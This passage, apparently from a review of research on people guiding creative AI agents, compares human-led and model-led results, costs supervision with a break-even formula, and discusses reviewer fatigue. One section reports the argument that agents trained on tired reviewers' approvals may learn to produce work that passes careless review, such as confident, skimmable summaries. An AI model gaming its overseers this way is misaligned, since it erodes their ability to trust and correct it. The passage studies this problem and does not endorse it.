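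The experiment also shows why people should do the rating. GPT-5 scored the human-led and model-led drawings about equally, although human raters scored the human-led drawings 0.68 points higher across all rounds. In the early rounds, GPT-5 gave higher scores to the model-led drawings. Wu and colleagues used an automated judge to score their *Alley Brawlers* branches, and it could have missed a difference that players would have noticed.

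Both directors could see the target, so the experiment measured how well they could bring a drawing closer to it. A film director whose target exists only in her head would have a further advantage over a model. If the aim were a good picture of a cat, with no target to match, the human advantage might shrink or disappear.

### Questions, suggestions and rewriting

In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) tested open-ended work by asking 486 people to invent a new use for a car feature, such as a camera, a speaker or the brakes. They randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group had no AI, and another used GPT-4.1 as an ordinary chatbot. The other three wrote a first idea alone and then each got a particular kind of help from the same model.

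In the model-led group, participants wrote up to ten words and the model rewrote them as a full idea, which participants could edit. The other two groups were human-led. In the suggestion mode, the model offered three alternative ideas and later three ways to develop the chosen one, and participants did the rewriting. In the question mode, the model supplied facts and analogies from other fields to help participants produce alternatives, then supplied questions about the one they picked. Four people from a car maker's innovation department rated every idea for originality and usefulness.

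In the second experiment, 640 participants invented products for university students that would sell for under £40, and students rated the results. The table shows how much each kind of help raised quality compared with no AI, along with participants' sense of ownership in the first experiment.

| Help from the model | Quality gain, car features (d) | Quality gain, student products (d) | Ownership, car features (1 to 7) |
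|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 0.55 | 0.50 | 5.03 |
| Questions | 0.36 | 0.49 | 5.71 |
| Suggestions | 0.13 | 0.04 | 5.24 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.02 | −0.08 | 4.99 |
| No AI | – | – | 6.11 |

Maier and colleagues had expected all four kinds of help to raise quality, since an earlier meta-analysis had found consistent gains when people create with language models. Only rewriting and questions did. The suggestion mode also kept a person in charge, but its gains were close to zero, so keeping a person in charge was not enough. In a sample of 20 conversations from each group, a quarter of the people who received suggestions added nothing of their own, and most of the rest added only minor details. People who answered questions developed their ideas much further. One proposed using car cameras for video calls, then turned the idea into a personal security system after learning from the model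 that the cameras work in low light.

Rewriting made the ideas more alike. Maier and colleagues measured diversity as the distance between each idea and the average of the others in its group. In the first experiment, diversity was 0.379 with questions, 0.343 without AI and 0.309 with rewriting. In one group of the second experiment, the model developed ideas in several steps and participants chose between versions. Those ideas were almost as varied as those from the question mode, so rewriting everything at once probably caused some of the similarity.

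Every group in both experiments gave the model some guidance, but the rewriting group gave almost none. In the sampled conversations, 90% of its members accepted the model's version without developing it, so they contributed only a prompt of ten words or fewer. The group's ideas still scored at least as well for quality as those from any other group. Based on these experiments, someone who wants one good idea has little reason to stay involved after writing the prompt. The main reasons to use the question mode are variety and ownership.

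Rated quality may also differ from what a studio needs. In the second experiment, students also said how likely they would be to buy each product. Purchase intent averaged 2.51 with the question mode, 2.50 with rewriting in several steps, and 2.34 for people without AI, but only 2.24 with one-step rewriting, despite its higher quality ratings. Maier and colleagues write that one-step rewriting also raised purchase intent, but their averages don't support this.

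In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), an experiment with older models, people wrote one story without AI and another with it the next day. An arrangement called Human Confirmation left writers out of the planning, and their second stories scored 0.43 points lower for quality than those written under an arrangement called Copilot. The stories were less interesting and less coherent. Writers who had done well alone on the first day also did worse under Human Confirmation than under the arrangements that let them plan. Newer models may plan better stories. But the participants came from the general public, and skilled creators may have more to lose when a model takes over, so a studio that employs good writers should be wary of results from people who write little.

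### AI teams and human teams

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, measured how well AI does with no people involved. They gave the same six problems to 114 human teams and to teams of language models. Some problems were familiar, such as reducing plastic waste or persuading employees to stay. Others were invented, such as coping with a pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". The human teams had three or six members and up to 12 minutes to agree on one idea.

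Five people rated 341 human ideas and 4,541 AI ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing their source. The creativity score was the product of the two ratings, so an idea had to be both new and useful to score well. AI teams averaged 0.297 and human teams 0.151, an effect size (d) of 1.50. Nearly all of the difference came from novelty (0.53 for AI teams and 0.31 for human teams) rather than usefulness (0.58 and 0.57). Adding the two ratings instead of multiplying them gave a similar result.

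Discussion among the models explained only a small part of the lead. Single models already averaged between 0.25 and 0.31, and the best form of discussion raised each model's average by roughly 0.04 to 0.06.

GPT-4.1 rewrote every idea in the same plain style, at about 100 words, so that raters would not recognise AI prose. This hid the source well but may have changed how good the human ideas seemed. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) tested a similar change. GPT-4 rewrote 200 human product ideas to sound like its own, and raters' willingness to buy the products hardly changed. The result ruled out effects larger than 2.3 percentage points, so style probably has little influence on ratings of short ideas, although it is a large part of a story or a song.

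The finding seems to conflict with earlier studies, in which the most creative people still beat language models. Those studies mostly used short tests, such as listing unusual uses for a household object or naming unrelated words, and software often scored the answers by how far apart their meanings were. Hu, Jiang and colleagues asked for complete solutions, had people judge them, and used newer models than many of the earlier studies. They suggest that a model's wide knowledge is more useful for combining several fields into a workable plan than for naming unrelated words.

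The choice of human participants also matters. Earlier studies could pick out their best individuals, while this one used ordinary teams recruited through universities, and just over half of the members were students. The best human idea scored 0.48 and the best AI idea 0.77, but the AI teams had 13 times as many chances to produce an outstanding one. The result might be different with experienced product designers who had a week to work.

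The experiment had no teams that mixed people and models, so it can't show whether a person would have improved the AI teams' ideas. It does suggest that a supervisor who only adds more ideas will often add weaker ones. But nobody in the experiment had a particular solution in mind, as a game designer supervising an agent would.

### Fit, ownership and enjoyment

Guidance can bring a work closer to what a person wanted without making it better for anyone else. It can also make the person feel that the work is theirs without changing it much. Researchers therefore need to measure quality, fit and sense of ownership separately, and a gain in one can come with a loss in another.

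In the first of Maier and colleagues' experiments, people who answered questions felt more ownership than people whose ideas the model rewrote (d = 0.57). Their average of 5.71 out of 7 was still below the 6.11 of people who had no AI. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) found a similar loss in writing. Two kinds of AI assistance lowered ownership scores by 1.03 and 0.85 points, and personalising the assistance raised them by 0.43. Careful design can recover some of the ownership people lose when they work with AI, but it didn't recover all of it in these studies.

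In *Comparing Experiences of Speech-Driven Game Modification*, Torii, Murakami and Ochiai (2026) studied human guidance in a fighting game. After each bout, a language model uses what the players have said to adjust some of the game's 91 kinds of settings, such as those for combat, physics and sound. Twenty-seven pairs of acquaintances tried three arrangements: each playing alone against the computer, playing against each other, and watching together as two computer fighters fought.

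Players enjoyed playing each other most, rating it 5.75 out of 7, compared with 5.26 for playing alone and 4.96 for watching. But their ratings of whether the game had changed in the direction they wanted didn't differ clearly between the three arrangements. The extra enjoyment may have come from having a human opponent, and Torii and colleagues say that their design can't separate the fun of changing the game from the fun of playing it. The experiment also had no arrangement in which the game changed without human guidance, so it doesn't show how much the players' guidance helped bring the game closer to what they wanted.

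In the interviews, ten pairs said they could tell the game had followed their requests because they felt the changes while playing. When they only watched, they might never see a new move, because the computer fighters didn't use it. A designer who reviews an agent's work from a video or a written summary could have the same trouble.

Players' wishes and the quality of the game could also conflict. Seven pairs said that when they played alone, their requests mostly made their own fighter stronger. The system could follow such requests exactly and still produce a game that nobody else would want to play. Torii and colleagues didn't ask outsiders to try the finished games, and they list this as future work.

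### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the comparisons that involved people and the result for Play2Code's machine playtester. The gains are measured on different scales, so they can't be compared directly across rows.

| Work | Who guided | Control | What was measured | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal drawings, Hu, Marjieh and colleagues | People | GPT-5, same number of rounds | Match to a target, rated by people | 1.01 points higher (d = 1.49) | GPT-5 saw code, not pictures |
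| Car-feature ideas, Maier and colleagues | People answering a model's questions | No AI | Quality, rated by experts | d = 0.36; model rewriting, 0.55 | No fully autonomous arm |
| Student products, Maier and colleagues | People answering a model's questions | No AI | Quality, rated by students | d = 0.49; model rewriting, 0.50 | No fully autonomous arm |
| Stories, *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* | Writers who kept the planning | Writers who didn't | Change in quality | 0.43 points better | Older models |
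| Applied ideas, Hu, Jiang and colleagues | Nobody; AI teams worked alone | Human teams | Novelty times usefulness, rated by people | AI ahead, d = 1.50 | No mixed teams |
| Fighting game, Torii and colleagues | Two players talking | One player talking | Enjoyment, 1 to 7 | 5.75 against 5.26 | Opponent changed too |
| *Alley Brawlers*, Wu and colleagues | One person's brief | No brief; a model's brief | Automated score out of 100 | 62.0 against 60.0 and 61.5 | One run per branch |
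| 50 browser games, Huang and colleagues | Student playtesters | Machine playtester | Observable criteria | Students ahead in every round | Students also saw the prompt |
| 200 browser games, Huang and colleagues | Machine playtester | An agent that doesn't play its games | Observable criteria | 66.8% against 52.2% | Systems differed in other ways |
| CHIEF's school film | Student film-makers | Unrefined film | Audience rating, 1 to 5 | 4.1 against 2.4 | No autonomous refinement |
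| PedaCo-Gen's teaching videos | Education experts | Baseline videos | Video quality | Significantly better | AI also guided the experts |
| HAICo's posters | People exploring ideas first | The same people using ChatGPT | Novelty, 1 to 5 | 3.22 against 2.41 | People guided both arms |
| Pictures from unusual concepts | Art students | Cultural Alien Sampler | Originality and harmony | About equal | Students only chose concepts |

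In several of the rows that favour people, the control received less work or a different kind of help. CHIEF's unrefined film is the clearest case. *Alley Brawlers* had much better controls, and the person's lead was small enough to be due to chance. The animal drawings are the main exception, because the arms were closely matched and people still had a large lead. That task also had a visible target, which gave the human instructors something definite to aim for.

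That pattern fits the idea that people help most when they know what the work should become, but it comes from comparing studies that used different tasks and models. No study in the table tests the idea directly by comparing branches in which a creator pursues her own idea, the agent works alone, or a model directs the agent.

RSIGame could run such a test with little change. Professional designers would each start a game, write down what they wanted it to become, and brief one branch when progress stalled. Players who knew nothing about the branches would rate the quality of all three. Each designer would rate how well each of her three branches matched her notes. She would recognise her own requests in the game, so another designer should also make the comparison blind, using only the notes.

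## What supervision costs and whether people can sustain it

A designer who plays a stalled game and writes a brief has less time for other games. If the agent has to wait for her reply, work on the game stops. She also needs a few minutes to find her place again if the request interrupts other work.

Other problems take longer to appear. A reviewer who judges version after version may become inconsistent and give the agent contradictory directions. Over months, she may lose some of the skill that made her opinion useful. A studio can estimate the financial cost of review time and delays fairly easily, but these slower losses are harder to estimate.

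### A break-even rule

Let v be the value in dollars of one point of quality, g the number of points that some form of help should add, and c its cost. The net value of the help is

N = v × g − c.

For a person's brief, the cost is

c = w × t + d × h,

where w is her hourly cost, t the hours of attention she gives (including the time to get back to her own work), h the hours the agent waits, and d the cost of each hour's delay. A studio should call a person when N is higher for her brief than for a model's brief, and higher than it would be if the studio spent the same money on more rounds without guidance.

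The gaps on *Alley Brawlers* put g at roughly two points over no brief and half a point over a model's brief. Suppose a reviewer paid $40 an hour takes half an hour to play the game and write the brief, and a model's brief costs $2. The agent's later work costs about the same in every branch, so it cancels out.

The person's brief then costs $20 and adds two points, so it is better than no brief if a point is worth more than $10. It costs $18 more than the model's brief and adds half a point more, so it is the better choice of the two only if a point is worth more than $36. The table shows how these thresholds change with the assumptions.

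| Assumptions | Cost of the person's brief | Point value needed to beat no brief | Point value needed to beat a model's brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour at $40 an hour | $20 | $10 | $36 |
| The same, plus 15 minutes lost to the interruption and a 12-hour wait at $1 an hour | $42 | $21 | $80 |
| Half an hour, but only half of each gap is real | $20 | $20 | $72 |
| Half an hour, and both gaps are noise | $20 | Never worth it | Never worth it |

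Whether a point is worth $10 depends on how much the game would earn. If each point adds 1% to revenue, a point is worth $5 for a game that would earn $500. The person's brief would then bring in $10 and cost $20, while the model's would bring in $7.50 and cost $2. For a game that would earn $20,000, a point is worth $200. The person's brief would then bring in $100 more than the model's for an extra $18, so it would be the better choice even if only half of each gap were real.

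The branch with no brief understates what further autonomous work could achieve, because it didn't get the extra $20. Wu and colleagues developed games for about a dollar each, so $20 would buy perhaps 20 more attempts from the same stalled build. If the attempts' scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 would average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. A standard deviation of about 1.1 points would therefore be enough for the best attempt to match the person's two-point gain.

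That calculation assumes that the studio can recognise the best attempt. If the automated judge's scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, the expected gain halves, and the standard deviation has to be about 2.1 points to compensate. A person could choose among the 20 games instead, but then the studio would have to pay for her time again.

Human supervision looks harder to justify when there are many games. Spending half an hour on each of the benchmark's 140 games takes 70 hours and costs $2,800, while developing all of them at $0.88 each costs about $123. A studio with that many games would do better to have its reviewers work only on the few that might earn substantial revenue.

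A designer applying the rule to her own game should define the gain as how much closer the game comes to what she wants, which the benchmark doesn't measure. If she enjoys the work, she may not need to count her time against that gain. The rule also assumes that she reviews as well in her tenth hour as in her first, and there is plenty of evidence against that.

### User fatigue before language models

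In the 1980s, the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a program that drew stick figures called biomorphs. The user picked a favourite from a screen of variants, and the program bred a new set from it with small random changes. The artist Karl Sims later used the same method to evolve abstract colour images from mathematical formulas. This method is called interactive evolution, and it relies entirely on a person to judge the images the software generates.

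A person can guide the software by pointing at the variants she likes, without a theory of beauty. But the software can produce variants indefinitely, and after enough screens she starts choosing carelessly or stops. Researchers named this user fatigue, and it forced them to keep the sets of variants small and the runs short.

The system that Fernando and colleagues built makes 100,000 comparisons to evolve one picture. A person who spent five seconds on each comparison would need about 139 hours.

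Developers can keep a person making the comparisons, rather than hand them to a model, and make better use of each answer. Ou (2023) tested this in *The Intelligence in the Loop* with software that simplifies 3D models by removing polygons, the small flat faces that make up their surfaces. The software shows an artist four simplified versions, the artist rates each from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), and an algorithm uses the ratings to choose the next four. This should take far fewer rounds than random mutation if the ratings reflect a stable preference.

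Two professional artists used the system in their daily work for three months. They gave the algorithm ratings in 134 runs, and only 16 of those ended with a satisfactory model. In a laboratory study with 20 people, most of them without professional 3D experience, 97 of 200 runs ended with a satisfactory model.

The artists' ratings were often inconsistent. One artist gave two identical models of a head a 4 and a 1 in the same round. He said his ratings depended on what he had seen before, and that he tended to mark one model in each round as terrible. He also sometimes changed his goal partway through, for example by deciding that appearance mattered more than removing polygons. The other artist gave a wheel full marks because he had seen only the front and missed the faulty geometry on the back. He also found it frustrating to see worse versions after a partly good one.

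Ou suspects human error started many of the failures and the algorithm made them worse, but acknowledges the study can't establish the cause. The algorithm treated every change of mind as noise, though an artist who learns what she wants by looking at versions will change her mind for good reasons. A system for creative work should let her say that her goal has changed, and then give her earlier ratings less weight.

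Hiring more experienced reviewers might not solve the problem. In another experiment, 60 people used similar systems to shorten news articles, adjust the colours of photographs or simplify 3D models. Novices' results matched those of more experienced participants on most measures, and novices were more satisfied with their results. In the photo task, the experienced participants went through significantly more rounds.

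This is weak evidence that expertise doesn't matter. In the 3D task, 80% of participants described themselves as novices or having no expertise, so the "experienced" group had little expertise. Many of the measures, such as a photograph's brightness or a summary's length, can't show which version is better. The experienced group did slightly better at preserving the surface of a 3D model, which required trained judgment. The result does suggest that experienced reviewers may ask for more rounds, and a studio should account for this in its estimate of t.

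### Eight tutors and a repetitive job

Ou's artists had a direct use for the models they rated. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, instead studied people who oversaw an AI system on someone else's behalf. Eight tutors on a university statistics course each reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, noting where the assistant had behaved badly and how it should have behaved. The researchers followed the tutors for three months through weekly meetings, questionnaires and two workshops.

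Five conversations a week is a light load, and the tutors found it manageable. They still called the work tiring, boring and "like a chore". One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", though the amount of time wasn't the problem. He had become a tutor to help students, but he couldn't see that his comments helped anybody.

The tutors' comments had no effect on the assistant for the first two months because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before they were used. The researchers then used them once, to rewrite the assistant's instructions so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less. The tutors could see that something had changed, but they remained unsure whether their later comments mattered.

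The tutors were also unsure what to ask for. One realised he had treated something as a fault in one conversation and its opposite as a fault in another. Nobody had decided exactly how the assistant should behave, so each tutor applied their own standard. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can fix this, because somebody has to choose the standard and take responsibility for it.

After two months, the researchers added six features. The tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. All but one tutor gave higher ratings than before for how well they understood and could perform the task, and the remaining tutor's rating stayed the same. However, the tutors rated the workload as somewhat less tolerable, perhaps because the end of term was approaching.

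The study had only eight tutors, about three weeks on the new interface and no comparison group, so it can't show how much any feature helped. The questionnaires also showed no clear difference in how stimulating the tutors found oversight and ordinary tutoring, despite their complaints in the workshops. But the two main complaints have counterparts in a studio. An employee who reviews 20 generated games for a client may not know what the client wants, and may never find out whether the agent used her notes. A designer reviewing her own game has neither problem, since she sets the standard and can check the next version herself.

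Supervision can also be rewarding. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a UK classroom trial in which human tutors supervised LearnLM, a tutoring model. The tutors approved the vast majority of its work, and three of them said in interviews that supervising it had helped them develop professionally. Students helped by the supervised model answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for students helped by a human tutor alone, although the difference could be due to chance. The tutors were supervising live teaching, which probably made it easier to see the point of their work.

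A reviewer who learns from the system she is reviewing may gradually adopt its standards, which Faas and colleagues warn could make her judgement less independent. A designer who learns about composition mainly from an agent's pictures could feel she was improving while her taste moved closer to the agent's.

### The argument that oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this kind of decline is a general problem with supervising agents. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more work a machine takes over, the less its operator practises that work and knows about what is going on. The operator still has to handle the rare and difficult cases, but is now badly prepared for them.

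They think agents make this worse. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than a person can read them, and repeatedly asks her to approve the next step, so she gets used to approving. If developers then treat her approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, it may learn to produce work that a tired person will accept, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

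In interviews, experienced programmers who supervised coding agents admitted to shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would follow its plan. Other studies found that people took fluent prose or citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. One study recorded weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model.

This is good evidence that people supervise agents carelessly, but weaker evidence that supervising agents makes them worse at it. Brain connectivity while someone writes an essay doesn't measure lasting skill, and people who take shortcuts may be sensibly saving effort. A direct test would measure how well the same people catch faults before and after months of supervision. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research of this kind.

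Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent carries out a long series of actions that the user has to follow as they happen. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, because explanations can be wrong and people rarely read them closely.

Their remedies fall into six groups:

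- **Friction:** the reviewer writes down her own view before she sees the agent's.
- **Decision design:** the agent works within set limits and presents related changes together.
- **Monitoring:** managers watch for signs of inattention, or plant known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them.
- **Training:** reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- **Scheduling:** reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks.
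- **Role design:** employers choose competent reviewers, reward careful work, and don't let people approve output that they benefit from.

Research on other kinds of automation supports many of these measures, but nobody has tested them together on people who supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying on AI too much.

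### From safety review to creative review

The argument applies only partly to creative review. A safety reviewer may have to catch one dangerous, possibly irreversible action among hundreds of routine ones. A creative reviewer has something to judge in every version, and a poor decision usually sets the work back only a few rounds, because she can return to a saved version. She can review ten pictures on Monday and not check on the agent again until Thursday with little harm.

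Some creative mistakes are closer to safety failures. If a generated film shows a real company's logo in the background of one shot, the studio may not be able to recall the film after release. Finding the logo takes the same patient attention as finding a dangerous command, so the studio should give that job to a fresh reviewer or an automated check rather than rely on the director to notice it while she is thinking about pacing.

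If a tired designer accepts a series of conventional levels and the developer uses her choices to train an automated judge, the judge will learn that she likes conventional levels. A studio that trains a judge on its creators' choices should use the ones they made when they were rested, and ask them to repeat a few on another day.

The loss of skill may also matter more in creative work, because people develop taste partly by making things. Someone who has approved animated fights but never made one by hand may dislike a punch without knowing why it looks weak or what to tell the agent to change. The students who made songs with AI often had only instinct to rely on. Regular work without the agent would be a sensible precaution, especially for beginners, though nobody has shown how much they need.

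The advice to separate reviewers from people who benefit from approval doesn't suit creative work, since it would exclude the creator, who has the strongest interest in the result and is the only person who knows what she meant. Writing down her view in advance is much more useful. If she describes how the fight should feel before she watches the agent's version, she can notice when a polished picture has changed her mind.

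### Five years with seventeen painters

*Where Does the Human End?* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the longest record of creative people adjusting to AI. It draws on yearly interviews with 17 Chinese digital painters from 2021 to 2025. In 2022, many dismissed AI pictures as soulless collages. Over the next two years, several began using AI for backgrounds, colour schemes and rough sketches, often because their colleagues or clients expected it. By 2025, the 14 painters still giving interviews had responded to AI in different ways.

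Six of the 14 said they were tired of seeing polished, similar AI pictures everywhere. One had muted several group chats to escape both the people showing off their latest output and the people complaining about it. This is good evidence that AI can make creative life tiring, but it doesn't show that supervising agents does, because the fatigue they described didn't come from having too much to approve.

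Five of the 14 painters reported lower pay, fewer opportunities or unemployment. One illustrator had been considered fast for finishing one concept drawing a week. With AI she could finish three or four a day for about the same money. Because she was so quick, clients asked for more options and more rounds of revision, which left her with more versions to deal with than before.

The break-even rule doesn't account for this problem. When painters' pay falls, w falls too, and under the rule the studio should call them more often. That may be efficient for the studio, but painters who can no longer make a living will leave, and the studio will eventually have fewer skilled people to call.

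Some painters also struggled to find anything left for them to do. In 2022, a design student called AI pictures "visual gibberish". Three years later, he said that AI could handle composition and colour, and that its line quality was nearly good enough. "I just don't know where I fit," he said, a concern that asking him to approve each picture would not have resolved.

Other painters decided for themselves which parts to keep doing. They chose the parts they cared about, which weren't necessarily the parts that AI did badly. One always drew the sketch by hand, let AI fill in the base colours, then corrected the result and painted the final details herself. Another used AI for backgrounds but never for a character's face, because otherwise she felt she was "approving someone else's work instead of drawing".

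The painters volunteered for the study, worked in one country's fast-moving commercial market, and mostly used image generators rather than agents that revise their own work. Meng and colleagues can't say how common each outcome is. But the interviews suggest that an arrangement a creator tolerates for one project may not last for years, and that she may care more about which decisions she keeps than how many.

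### Fewer and better requests

It is hard to find figures on how often people interrupt creative agents or how often the agents ask for help, so the nearest evidence comes from related work. In Ou's field study, the artists ended 415 of 549 runs (about three-quarters) after the first set of models, without asking for further optimisation. The tutors supervising LearnLM also approved most of its work.

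A low rate of intervention may mean that the system is doing well or that the reviewer has stopped looking closely. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time falls while approvals stay constant, or whether people spend no longer on complicated work than on simple work. Either could be a sign of inattention, although an experienced reviewer may just be quicker.

Some designs use a rule to limit how often the agent can request human input. RSIGame's stall test can trigger a request for a brief at most once every nine rounds, whereas a gate after each round would trigger nine.

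A studio can reduce requests further by agreeing in advance on what the agent may change. For instance, it could let the agent repair controls and unreadable text freely but require it to ask before changing the characters or the lighting. Meng and colleagues propose a similar control for painting software, where an artist could lock the layer with a character's face and leave the background open to AI. Such limits would protect the decisions a creator wants to keep without asking her about the rest.

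The agent can also group its questions. If it has changed the lighting in 12 rooms, the designer could look at them together and write one comment. The tutors asked for something similar because they were tired of repeating the same feedback on similar conversations. Grouping works only if the items are alike, so the designer should also be able to open each room separately.

How the agent presents a choice also affects how long a person takes to make it. In Ou's tests with text summaries and photographs, people who compared two results answered faster and needed fewer rounds than people who rated one result at a time on a slider. A designer should therefore see the new version beside the best earlier one. She should also be able to answer "no difference" or "I don't know", since forcing a preference would give the agent a direction she didn't intend.

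A designer will sometimes be too tired to answer even well-designed requests well. She could check for this by having the software occasionally include a version with a known fault, such as a level that nobody can finish. If she approves it, she should take a break before making decisions about the real game. It would be best to keep the results private, because a designer who thinks her employer is counting her mistakes may start hunting for planted faults and pay less attention to whether the game is good.
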